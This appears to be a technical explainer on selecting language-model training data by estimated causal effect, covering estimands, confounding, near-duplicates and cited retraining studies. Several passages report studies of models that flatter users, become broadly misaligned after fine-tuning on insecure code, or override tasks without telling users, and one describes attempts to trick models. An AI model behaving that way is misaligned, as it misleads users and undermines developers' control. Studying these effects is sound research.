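# Choosing Training Examples for Language Models by Their Estimated Causal Effect

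## What it means for a training sentence to have a causal effect

Developers select a language model's training data to remove spam, save computing time, or shape how the finished model behaves. To shape behaviour, they can estimate each training sentence's causal effect, which is how the trained model would differ if they had left that sentence out. They then keep the sentences with a good estimated effect and remove the rest.

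Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 50,000 example conversations and then finds that it has an unwanted habit, such as overusing bold type or telling every unhappy user that their feelings are valid. The company could delete the examples that show the habit and retrain the model. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried this for a range of habits in OLMo, an open family of language models. For most of these habits, the deletions changed very little, whether a language model or a more elaborate method picked the examples.

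No standard method exists for doing better. But a developer can assemble a working sequence of steps from experiments that train models on random subsets of data, training data attribution (any method that traces a model's behaviour to the training examples behind it), causal inference with text, and retraining studies from 2025 and 2026.

### How a model uses its examples

A language model uses a large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next piece of text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the parameters start at random values, and the training program works through web pages, books and code in small groups called batches. After each batch, it shifts the parameters slightly to make the text in that batch more probable. Recent models are typically trained in a single pass over the data (*Causal Estimation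 of Memorisation Profiles*, 2024). A sentence that occurs once therefore contributes to one small shift, but every later shift starts from the parameters that sentence helped to set.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. Preference training comes next. The model writes two responses to a prompt, an annotator picks the better one, and training makes responses like it more likely.

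Aligned data is training text chosen because training on it makes the model behave as its developers intend. This definition depends on the text's effect on the model, which is harder to establish than how the text reads. Aligned data can be added at any stage of training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added positive synthetic text about AI to a pretraining corpus and tested whether also filtering out existing discussion of AI would help. Filtering brought only marginal gains, which shrank after the later training stages.

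### Potential outcomes for one sentence

Statisticians define a causal effect through potential outcomes, the outcomes that would follow from each available choice, whether or not anyone makes that choice. For a training sentence, the treatment is including it. The outcome is a behaviour score: a number for how often or how strongly the trained model shows a given behaviour on a fixed set of prompts. Y(1) is the score of the model trained with the sentence. Y(0) is the score of the model trained without it, all else equal. The individual treatment effect is the difference:

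τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

Suppose the behaviour is flattery, and the score is the share of 1,000 prompts on which the model flatters the user. If the model flatters on 312 prompts when trained with the sentence and on 309 when trained without it, the effect is 0.003. Flattery is unwanted, so a positive effect counts against the sentence. A gap of three prompts could be noise, since two training runs on identical data can differ by that much when the examples are in a different order.

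*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies the same definition to a whole stage of training, with the treatment equal to 1 if the stage took place and 0 if it did not. It also restates the basic difficulty of causal inference, that only one of the two outcomes is ever observed. If a patient took a drug, for example, no one can observe what would have happened without it. Model developers can train again without the sentence, but this is expensive. One retraining per example would mean 50,000 retrainings for the company above, and researchers sometimes skip even one. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) reports safety gains from training on questions that contain reasoning traps. Some of those questions touched on safety, and the researchers did not retrain with that subset removed. They therefore have Y(1) but not Y(0), and they acknowledge that they cannot isolate the subset's contribution.

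The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over many units. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's `Factual' Predictions* (2022), an early application to training data, asked what the same model would predict if its training data had not paired Barack Obama with Chicago more often than with any other place, and averaged the differences in prediction over many pairs of names. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) points out that the average is the best guess at a unit's effect, in terms of mean squared error, if nothing else is known about that unit. The unit's true effect may be larger or smaller.

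For selection, an overall average is no help, because it gives every sentence the same number. A developer needs the conditional average treatment effect, the average among units that share certain features:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here X might record a sentence's topic, its length, or whether it contains an apology. Marketing analysts use this quantity to decide which customers should get which offer, and *Feature Selection Methods for Uplift Modeling and Heterogeneous Treatment Effect* (2020) describes how they estimate it from customers' features. The same reasoning applies when sentences replace customers and inclusion in the training set replaces the offer. However, a single example's effect on a full training set is typically close to zero, so *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) instead defines an average marginal effect over random subsets.

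### Confounding, randomisation and the propensity score

A confounder affects both the outcome and which units get the treatment, so it distorts a plain comparison. Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* with data on 9,212 toy cars on sale at Amazon. Raising a car's price loses sales, but the data showed almost no relation between price and sales, because cars with a famous brand or a television character tend both to cost more and to sell better at any given price.

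Data filters have the same problem. The usual evidence for a filter is that a model trained on the filtered text beats one trained on a random subset of equal size. But a filter that removes 40% of a corpus may remove 5% of one topic and 95% of another, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Gate-Support Decomposition*. Topic therefore affects both which examples pass and how well the model performs. To separate the effect of selecting examples from the effect of changing the topic mix, they build four training sets of the same size. Two draw on all examples and two only on those that passed the filter. Within each pair, one set keeps the original topic mix and the other uses the filter's mix. In a test on Korean–English retrieval, choosing passed examples while holding the topic mix fixed gained 29.7 held-out items on average. Changing the topic mix had no effect distinguishable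 from noise. The filter did pick more useful examples in this case, but a comparison with a random subset could not have established that. Han and colleagues still decline to call the gain "quality", because correct labels, length and formatting could each explain it.

Selecting datasets that happen to have a property can mislead in a similar way. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) uses artificial languages, where the researchers control how each corpus is generated. Selecting corpora in which a pattern is common also selects the languages that tend to produce it, so a difference between the trained models may come from the language rather than the pattern. Intervening to put the pattern into a corpus avoids this problem.

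Randomisation removes confounding by assigning treatment by chance, so that treated and untreated units are alike on average in every respect, recorded or not. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) used an existing random split between the training and test documents of Pythia, an open family of models. The two sets served as treatment and control groups to test whether giving a document slightly more weight made the model memorise it. The effect was close to zero.

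When treatment was not randomised, propensity scores can correct some of the resulting bias. A unit's propensity score is the probability that it receives the treatment, given its observed features. Suppose an old filter kept nine in ten cooking answers and one in ten medical answers. The propensity scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and weighting each surviving answer by 1/0.9 or 1/0.1 restores the original balance of topics. Weighting does not correct for differences in features that nobody recorded, and it could not restore the medical answers if the filter had dropped all of them. *FAST* (2022) uses this idea to prepare training text for models that write in a requested style. A classifier estimates how likely each output's style was, given its context, and the procedure then resamples the data so that unlikely pairings of style and context appear more often.

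### Why good-looking text can have a bad effect

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues find in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can make a model less safe even when no example looks harmful. They scored the examples with a gradient-based method and removed the suspect ones, which made models from three families harder to attack. The removed data included failed tool calls and arithmetic problems written as stories, which no content filter would be designed to catch.

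Safety examples may themselves have unwanted effects. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training causes models to override the task they were given without telling the user. To test this, the researchers had a language model label every conversation in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection. They kept only the conversations it confidently marked as unrelated to safety and trained a model on them with the training settings unchanged. If the labels are right, this gives a usable Y(0) for safety examples as a group, but not for any single example.

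Text that looks bad can be harmless or even useful for training. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models pretrained on a raw pool of text with models pretrained on versions cut down by common filters, including an English filter that kept 28.2% of the pool and a repetition filter that kept 45.3%. Given enough training, the models trained on the raw pool outperformed those trained on any filtered version. However, these filters discard so much that the filtered models had far less distinct text to learn from. The experiment also measured general performance, so it doesn't show how the discarded text affects a specific trait such as honesty.

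A language-model judge that flags flattering examples measures how much each one resembles flattery. Resemblance is often a decent predictor of an example's effect, but the prediction can be wrong. The example may have hundreds of near-copies, so that removing it alone changes nothing. The model may have already learned to flatter in pretraining, before fine-tuning began. Or the examples that cause flattery may not look like flattery, as was the case with the story problems.

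Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow bad material, such as insecure code, to become harmful in unrelated conversations. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) identified internal features of the model that cause this tendency, then searched for pretraining-style documents that strongly activate them. The paper notes that these matches do not establish that the documents helped cause the features. Testing this directly would have meant adding or removing such documents and training again, which required more computing power than was available. Studies that select preference data with outside models also rarely test whether each selected item is beneficial, according to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*.

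### The effect on a model and the effect on a reader

"The causal effect of a text" can also mean its effect on a person who reads it. Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*, ask whether a politely worded complaint gets a faster response, and how much a positive review raises sales. The treatment is a property of the text and the outcome is what people do, so no model needs to learn from the text.

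Text can have a good effect on its reader and a bad effect on a model trained on it. For example, a flattering reply may please the customer who reads it, but training a model on thousands of such replies may make it flatter users.

Both kinds of effect have been used to choose or weight training data. Reddy and colleagues filter on an approximation of the effect on the model. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) instead uses the effect on readers, fine-tuning on records of how people responded to past texts and correcting for superficial features that happened to go along with success. Typical outcomes in that paper are whether patients take their medication after a message and whether visitors become customers. Randomised tests would give cleaner data but cost more. The lecture notes *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) sketch a related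 correction for ratings, which weights the answers by inverse probability so that a second model learns how an answer's content affects its rating, separately from its style.

Some work uses a classifier to stand in for the reader. *CFL* (Madhavan, Garg and colleagues, 2023) computes an "average treatment effect" for single words by masking a word, substituting likely alternatives, and recording how a toxicity score changes. In its example, a sentence calling people of one gender stupid scores 0.92. Swapping the gender word lowers the average to 0.88, an effect of 0.04, while swapping "stupid" lowers it to 0.05, an effect of 0.87. The method combines the word effects into a sentence score and penalises the language model for generating sentences that score high. Swapping words guards against confounding. *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation* (Madhavan and Wadhawan,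 2023) reports that one ordinary classifier gave the word "gay" a toxicity of 0.470, because it often occurs in toxic text, while the swapping method gave 0.167. But the calculation doesn't compare models trained with and without the sentence, so a low score is not evidence that the sentence is good to train on.

### Data curation as an intervention

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, argue that many decisions in building a language model are causal questions. They write them all in one notation, where X is the context, A is the developer's choice and Y is the outcome. For pretraining, X covers the sources and the training context, A is the mixture proportions (the share of text drawn from each source, such as books, code or forums), and Y is the model's later performance. They note that curation can go wrong unnoticed, for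 example when toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of dialect or when deleting duplicates alters how often a fact appears.

Frauen and colleagues' position paper leaves estimation in pretraining as a research opportunity. Retraining for every candidate mixture is often infeasible, so they suggest learning a model that predicts performance from the mixture's proportions. Even if this succeeded, it wouldn't score individual sentences, because raising the share of forum text from 10% to 15% changes a vast number of them at once. Their warning about outcomes does apply to single sentences. If the only available judge favours long answers, collecting more of its verdicts makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

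*Valuing Training Data via Causal Inference for In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to selecting individual examples by their estimated treatment effect. It estimates each example's average marginal effect from randomly drawn subsets and keeps the examples with the highest values, which raised accuracy by an average of 14.1% over random choice. But the chosen examples go into the model's prompt, and no parameters change. This makes the experiment practical, because testing another subset requires running the model again but not retraining it. For ordinary training, it is hard to find a published method that estimates such an effect for each sentence from randomised runs and then filters on it. The closest methods use gradients to approximate the effect.

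## Deciding which effect to estimate

Two developers can both estimate "the effect of a sentence" correctly and get different numbers. One may measure the effect of removing the sentence from the full training set, and the other the effect of adding it to a random half of that set. Statisticians call the quantity that an estimate should approximate the estimand. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, argues that papers on attribution usually disagree because they estimate different quantities, and seldom because of the quality of their estimators. The choice of estimand matters for filtering because different estimands can rank the same sentences differently.

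A developer has to decide which other data the model trains on, how large a piece of text to score, what to do to that text, what to measure in the trained model, and whether to estimate the effect for one training run or the average over many.

### The rest of the training set

Let D be the full training set, N the number of examples in it, and U(S) the behaviour score of a model trained on a subset S. The leave-one-out effect of example i compares a model trained on everything with a model trained on everything except i:

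LOO(i) = U(D) − U(D \ {i})

The effect of removing a single example is the right quantity for a developer who plans to delete that example and keep the rest. In a large training set, this effect is usually close to zero. Training typically minimises an average over all N examples, so each has a weight of 1/N. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats removal as lowering that weight to zero. With 50,000 examples, this changes 0.002% of the total weight.

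Other examples may also teach the same thing. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) gives an extreme case, using a classifier that labels each new item from the most similar training examples. Only three training examples had a nonzero leave-one-out effect. After the researchers duplicated every example, none did, although the data contained the same information.

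*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* found something similar in a neural network. The researchers tampered with a few training images to make the network mislabel certain pictures. Deleting up to half of the training images at random did not stop the mislabelling, so removing any single image from the full set had almost no effect on it. But a network trained on very few images did not mislabel the pictures, so adding some images to smaller subsets must have had an effect. The mislabelling began when the network was trained on somewhere between 10% and 50% of the data.

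The average marginal effect (AME) captures such contributions by averaging over random subsets:

AME(i) = E[U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)]

Here S contains each of the other examples with probability p. The paper draws p from a range of values because no one knows in advance which subset size will be informative.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its members. It averages example i's contribution over all subsets of a given size, then averages over the sizes:

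Shapley(i) = (1/N) Σₖ mean of [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S)] over all S of size k that exclude i, for k = 0, …, N − 1

The Shapley value equals the average marginal effect (AME) when p, the probability of including each training example, is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) places the leave-one-out effect and the Shapley value in one family, whose members differ only in how much weight they give to subsets of each size. The leave-one-out effect puts all its weight on the largest subset. The Banzhaf value, another member, weights every subset equally, which makes it the AME at p = 1/2.

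### How near-duplicates change the ranking

Suppose sentences a and b are near-duplicates and sentence c is unique. Training on a, b or both raises a model's flattery score by 10 points, and training on c raises it by another 4. A model trained on all three therefore scores 14 points higher than one trained on none of them.

Removing *a* alone changes nothing, because *b* remains. Adding *a* to a random subset raises flattery by 10 points, but only if *b* is absent. If the subset includes *b* with probability p = 1/2, the average effect is 5 points. If p = 0.9, the average is 1 point, because *b* is absent only one time in ten.

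| Estimand | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| AME, p = 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| AME, p = 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Removing a and b together lowers flattery by 10 points, even though their leave-one-out effects add up to zero.

If the developer can delete two sentences, ranking them by the AME at p = 1/2 leads to deleting a and b, which cuts flattery by 10 points. Ranking them by the leave-one-out effect leads to deleting c and one of the duplicates, which cuts it by 4. But if the developer can delete only one sentence, the leave-one-out effect is the better choice, because it leads to deleting c, which cuts flattery by 4 points, while the AME leads to deleting a or b, which doesn't reduce flattery at all.

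Choosing by AME can also fail when the developer wants the behaviour. Suppose the effects were the same but the behaviour was admitting uncertainty, and the developer could keep only two sentences. Choosing by AME would mean keeping a and b, which give 10 points, although a and c would give 14.

More copies make this worse. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) shows that when n interchangeable examples are jointly worth u, each has a Shapley value of u/n and a Banzhaf value of u/2ⁿ⁻¹. With three copies of sentence a, these values are 3.3 and 2.5, so c now ranks first under both. With ten copies, each copy's Banzhaf value is about 0.02, although the group still adds 10 points.

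A filter that deletes the lowest-valued examples first therefore starts with the largest groups. This does no harm until it deletes a group's last member. Brajovic and colleagues saw signs of this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images, where they estimated Banzhaf values from either 1,000 or 10,000 trained models. Deleting by either set of estimates worked better than random deletion until about half the data was gone. After that, the estimates from 10,000 models did much worse than random deletion, while those from 1,000 models still did slightly better. More models should make the estimates more accurate, so the estimand is a more likely cause of the poor result than noise.

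They also found that the best 5% of the data to keep may not all be in the best 10%, so a developer needs to know roughly how much data to keep before ranking it.

### Tokens, sentences, documents and sources

One way to handle near-duplicates is to score them as a single unit. In the example above, the pair {a, b} has a leave-one-out effect of 10 and c has an effect of 4, so the pair correctly ranks above c. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* uses larger units. It groups examples by the user or website they came from and estimates effects for both the groups and the examples within them. A larger unit tends to have a larger effect, which is easier to measure, but deleting it removes good text along with bad.

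Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested much smaller units by filtering single tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and predicts. They wanted to stop models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, without weakening the models' knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

To find medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They labelled as medical the tokens that strongly activated medical features, along with some neighbouring tokens, and trained a small classifier on these labels. They used this classifier to filter FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. For comparison, they used another classifier to pick out whole medical documents.

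One study tried two ways of filtering a token. With loss masking, the model still reads the token but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. These are different treatments of the same unit, because only masking leaves the token as context for later words.

The main comparison used models with 521 million parameters and filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. The outcome was loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. When both methods worsened medical prediction equally, token filtering worsened biology prediction less than document filtering did.

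The advantage grew with model size. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and asked how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered model on medical text. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train the model with token removal, and about 1/30 of that used to train the model with document filtering.

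This is good evidence that smaller units can help, but the classifier selected tokens for being about medicine. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this is a proxy, because some text improves medical ability without containing medical knowledge. Medicine also has its own vocabulary, whereas whether a reply is flattering depends on how it relates to the user's message, so individual tokens may be much weaker evidence of flattery.

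A later comparison is less clear-cut. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with about a billion parameters, using either token or document filtering to filter 20% of tokens. Compared with no filtering, token filtering raised the loss on correct medical answers by 3.04, while document filtering raised it by 1.27. But token filtering also raised the loss on biology answers more, by 1.01 compared with 0.44. They tested only one filtering rate per method at this size, so it's unclear whether a stricter document filter would have matched the token filter.

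A line of text is larger than a token and smaller than a document. *FLUX* (2026) filters web text for general quality. It replaced a rule that rejected whole documents for containing blocklisted words with one that cuts individual lines. This change and a new quality filter together produced the project's first dataset to beat both outside datasets it was compared with. Because both changes came at once, the comparison doesn't show how much the smaller unit contributed.

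For fine-tuning, the smallest practical unit to include or remove is often a whole prompt and response. If a developer deletes one flattering sentence from a response, the sentences around it may stop making sense, and the model will learn from the incoherent response.

### Removing, reweighting and rewriting

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) describes a training set as a list of weights, one for each available example. A weight of 0 leaves the example out, 1 includes it as normal, and 2 doubles its contribution. Adding an example changes its weight from 0 to 1, and removing it does the reverse.

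Many attribution methods estimate the effect of a tiny change in a training example's weight and scale it up to predict the effect of removing the example. This works only if the score changes roughly in proportion to the weight. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines do not respond this smoothly to changes in weight, though developers can often adjust them so that they do.

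Rewriting an example sets the old version's weight to 0 and adds a new version with a weight of 1. The effect therefore depends on what the model learns from the new text, which a score for the old text cannot measure.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these actions on the same examples. They took 64,000 examples from the Tulu 3 fine-tuning collection and studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question the model cannot reliably answer. For each of four models, they ranked the examples with influence functions, which approximate, without retraining, the effect of slightly reweighting an example. They then selected the 1,600 examples predicted to help abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to harm it most.

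They retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses with stock sentences that either declined to answer or agreed to comply. Deletion and doubling had weak and unstable effects, did not reliably beat doing the same to random examples, and sometimes changed abstention in the wrong direction. Other weights produced no consistent pattern either.

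Rewriting worked much better. This table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the selected responses had been replaced with ones that declined to answer:

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
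| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

Adding 1,600 refusals to a training set would probably make a model refuse more, so the important comparison is with random examples rewritten in the same way. For OLMo2-7B, rewriting random examples raised abstention by about 3 points, while rewriting selected ones raised it by 13 to 16. But rewriting the "harmful" examples also lowered the share of this model's abstentions that were justified, from 77% to 68%.

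Luo and colleagues found the same contrast when they tested OLMo2-7B on refusing harmful requests. On one set of attempts to trick the model, its safety score was 79.2% before any change. Doubling the weight of the examples predicted to help gave 77.9%, and deleting those predicted to harm gave 78.4%. Rewriting the examples predicted to help as refusals raised the score to 88.0%, and rewriting them as agreement to comply lowered it to 33.4%. However, the refusal version lowered the score on a test of unnecessary refusals from 51.6% to 25.2%.

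The scores predict the effect of deleting examples poorly, which is discouraging for a developer who only wants to filter the data. They still seem useful for finding which examples to edit.

Researchers can also edit pretraining data. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) propose a way to test how particular documents affect a model. The researcher selects test questions on which the model shows the behaviour, finds training documents that might be responsible, then edits or replaces them and repeats that part of training from a saved copy of the model. Everything else stays the same, so the difference between the original and repeated runs estimates the effect of the edit.

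They tried the recipe on facts that OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had just learned, such as the country in which a place lies. Replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in that stretch of training, made the models less accurate on those facts. But accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what always guessing the most common answer would achieve. To suppress learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either half, or 17% to 44% of the total.

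Nadkarni and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing how much text to change. A small edit tests a precise hypothesis but may be too weak to have an effect. A large replacement is more likely to have one, but it also changes word frequencies and the mix of topics, which makes the cause harder to identify.

Moving relevant documents earlier in training also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 12% to 59% on a set of school science questions that it would normally have learned later. The documents came from a keyword search. On every dataset tested, keyword search did better than a search based on a neural network's measure of similarity.

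### Loss or behaviour

The outcome can be the model's loss on a reference text, such as a reply that flatters the user, or a behaviour score based on what the model writes. Loss takes little compute to measure and changes smoothly with the parameters, as gradient methods require. It can also reveal differences between small models that accuracy would hide. Glarou and Jaggi measured loss on correct answers for this reason, since small models' accuracy can be close to chance.

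But a model can become less likely to produce one particular flattering reply and still flatter users in other words. The study of abstention may have had a similar problem, because Luo and colleagues computed their influence scores from the probability of 300 short reference answers but tested the models by having another language model judge whether their responses abstained. This mismatch could partly explain the weak result for deletion and reweighting, but their comparison does not separate its effect from that of errors in the influence scores.

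Measuring an effect by loss can also favour one treatment over another. Rathi and Radford point out that loss masking acts directly on the loss for medical tokens, so they also gave their largest models medical exam questions. The models trained on filtered data scored near chance on two of the exams, which confirmed that they had lost medical ability as well as getting worse at predicting medical text.

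A developer who cares about flattery should therefore define the effect by a behaviour score, even if the method has to use loss as a substitute. The developer should also check on some retrained models that changes in loss correlate with changes in the score. The outcome could also be how human readers respond, which requires different data.

### One training run or the average of many

Training runs on the same data can differ because of random choices, such as the order of the examples. We can estimate the average effect of the data over these choices, or we can fix them and estimate the effect on one particular model, which Ilyas and Engstrom call single-model attribution. If everything except the data is fixed, every difference in the output comes from the data, so a method could in principle predict it perfectly. Even a perfect estimate of the average effect cannot perfectly predict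 the effect in each individual run.

To learn why an existing model flatters its users, a developer can estimate a training example's effect on the run that produced that model. A developer choosing data for a model not yet trained can use the average effect across runs instead, because an example may matter under one ordering of the data but not another. Repeating single-model attribution over several runs gives an estimate of this average.

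Keeping everything else fixed is difficult. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of pretraining from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute the differences to dividing training among several processors, and ran each condition three or five times to allow for them.

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this noise. They trained models on random subsets of the data and divided the variance between repeated runs on one subset by the variance between subsets. The typical ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a language model that matches questions to answers, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. Repeating the training therefore changed the image classifier's result more than changing the data did. Averaging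 five runs per subset would reduce its ratio to about 0.7. These subsets differ in many examples, so the effect of a single sentence would be far harder to detect amid the same noise.

Removing training data can also change how much results vary between training runs without changing their average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore propose comparing the whole distribution of results over runs. In a small regression problem, removing one data point barely moved the average prediction but greatly increased the spread between runs. If removing a sentence left average flattery at 31% but made individual runs range from 20% to 42%, the change would matter to a company that planned to release only one model.

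Some training data also depends on the model being trained. In preference training, for example, removing an early example may change which responses the model later writes for annotators to compare. Rege distinguishes two estimands. The first is the effect on the final model if the later data stays the same, and the second is the effect if the altered model generates new data. The two can have opposite signs, and Rege proves that rerunning the training on the old data is not enough, in general, to determine the second. In supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples, the two are the same.

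## The assumptions, and where language-model training breaks them

Each effect in the previous section compares two models trained in different ways. A developer who trains only one of them has to infer the other's outcome, and four standard assumptions make that inference valid. For each candidate sentence i, from 1 to n, let Aᵢ be 1 if the training set includes it and 0 if not, let Xᵢ be its recorded features, and let Yᵢ be its observed outcome.

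- Consistency: if Aᵢ = a, then Yᵢ = Yᵢ(a).
- Exchangeability: Yᵢ(a) is independent of Aᵢ, at least among sentences with the same Xᵢ.
- Positivity: 0 < P(Aᵢ = 1 | Xᵢ = x) < 1 for every x that occurs.
- No interference: Yᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ) = Yᵢ(aᵢ).

Most methods of scoring training examples also assume that the effects of separate examples add up, and that an effect measured in one training setup holds in another.

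### Consistency

Consistency fails when a treatment comes in several versions. *Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) gives the example of how having a single parent affects a child's final school mark. "Single parent" could mean someone who raised the child alone for a month or for 18 years, and the mark may differ between the two.

"Including a sentence" is just as vague, because training may use the sentence once or many times, early or late, and at a high or low learning rate (which controls how far each batch shifts the parameters).

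Repeating a training example can greatly increase its effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, pretrained an OLMo 2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and inserted the answers to benchmark questions into its training data. Inserting an answer four times inflated the model's accuracy on such questions by about 1 percentage point, while inserting it 144 times inflated it by 19 points.

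The effect of training examples also depends on the learning rate. For models that outsiders can fine-tune only through a company's service, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that training on the same examples at a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of emergent misalignment and preserved 97.7% of performance on the intended task.

The effect of a training example can reverse depending on when the model trains on it. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a very small network to list the features of animals and plants. It learned to separate animals from plants first, and mammals from birds later. Training on "dog" at first helped the network with "sparrow", since both are animals, but later made it worse at "sparrow", since only the dog is a mammal. Retraining without "dog" confirmed the reversal. They also found abrupt changes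 in estimated influence in language models.

Paraphrases make it unclear what counts as leaving a sentence out. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed 74.4% of a set of test passages word for word, although none of them appeared verbatim in its training data. It presumably learned them from overlapping or similar text. Deleting one exact string may therefore leave most of its content in the training set.

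Consistency holds by design if the developer fixes the number of passes and the learning rate and reshuffles the data for each run. Including a sentence then means including it at a random position, and the estimate averages over positions. If a sentence's estimated effect depends strongly on where in the run it appeared, that average may not describe any actual run well. Paraphrases are best treated as one unit that the developer includes or excludes together.

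### Exchangeability and positivity

Exchangeability means that the included and excluded sentences would have had the same average outcome if the developer had treated them alike. Choosing which sentences to include by coin flip guarantees this, while a curation rule usually introduces confounding.

In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) show how large the resulting error can be. A membership inference attack is an attempt to work out whether a model was trained on a given text, often from how well the model predicts it. They fine-tuned a small Pythia model on half of a collection of press-statement titles from the Biden White House. Given one random title from each half, the model was better at predicting the title it had been trained on about 60% of the time. When they replaced the held-out half with titles from the second Trump administration,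 the figure rose above 95%. Most of that apparent effect of training came from the difference in language between the two administrations. Weighting the titles by propensity scores brought the figure back to about 60%.

A developer can look for this problem by training a classifier to tell included sentences from excluded ones. If it beats chance on sentences it wasn't trained on, the groups differ. If it doesn't, they may still differ in something the classifier wasn't given, such as an annotator's opinion. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) stress in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* that researchers cannot test exchangeability with observational data alone. They also need an experiment or knowledge of how the curation rule worked.

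When randomisation is impossible, the developer can compare sentences that share the features the selection rule used. These features should normally exist before training. Schomaker warns against adjusting for a mediator, a variable through which the treatment acts. The trained model's loss on a sentence is a mediator, because including the sentence in training lowers that loss. Comparing only sentences with equal loss would therefore hide part of the effect.

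Positivity requires that every kind of sentence had some chance of being included and some chance of being left out. Randomisation also guarantees this. Schomaker describes two ways positivity can fail without it. The treatment may be impossible for some units, or so rare among them that a finite sample contains no treated cases. A filter that deletes every text containing a blocklisted word gives those texts no chance of being included, and reweighting the remaining texts cannot make up for their absence.

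Adjusting for more features makes exchangeability more plausible but positivity harder to satisfy, because each combination of features needs both included and excluded sentences. In a set of 50,000 examples, ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, with an average of about 49 examples each. Twenty features give over a million combinations, far more than there are examples.

One check is to estimate each sentence's probability of inclusion and of exclusion. Schomaker suggests treating values below about 0.01 as a likely violation, though this check can miss kinds of text that are absent from the data. Near-violations make estimates unstable. In Even and colleagues' weighting scheme, an excluded sentence that had a 0.99 probability of inclusion counts 0.99/0.01 = 99 times, so a few such sentences can dominate the result.

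A developer who still controls the filter can prevent the problem by letting through a random 2% of what it would reject and rejecting a random 2% of what it would keep. Otherwise, the developer can claim an effect only for the kinds of text that appear in both the kept and the rejected text.

### No interference

Interference occurs when one unit's treatment changes another unit's outcome. In a vaccine trial, for example, an unvaccinated person is less likely to be infected if their neighbours are vaccinated. Interference is unavoidable in language-model training because every example changes the parameters the model uses to process all the others.

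The effect of training data can depend heavily on what other data the model is trained on. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on insecure code became broadly misaligned, and that training it on 200 more samples of harmless material completely suppressed the misalignment. Adding those samples therefore reduces the insecure code's effect on the final model from large to almost none.

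One solution is to train many models on random subsets of the data and treat each run as a unit. The data in one run cannot affect the model from another, so there is no interference between units. Examples still interact within each run, but the average marginal effect includes those interactions. The estimate is valid for subsets drawn in the same way.

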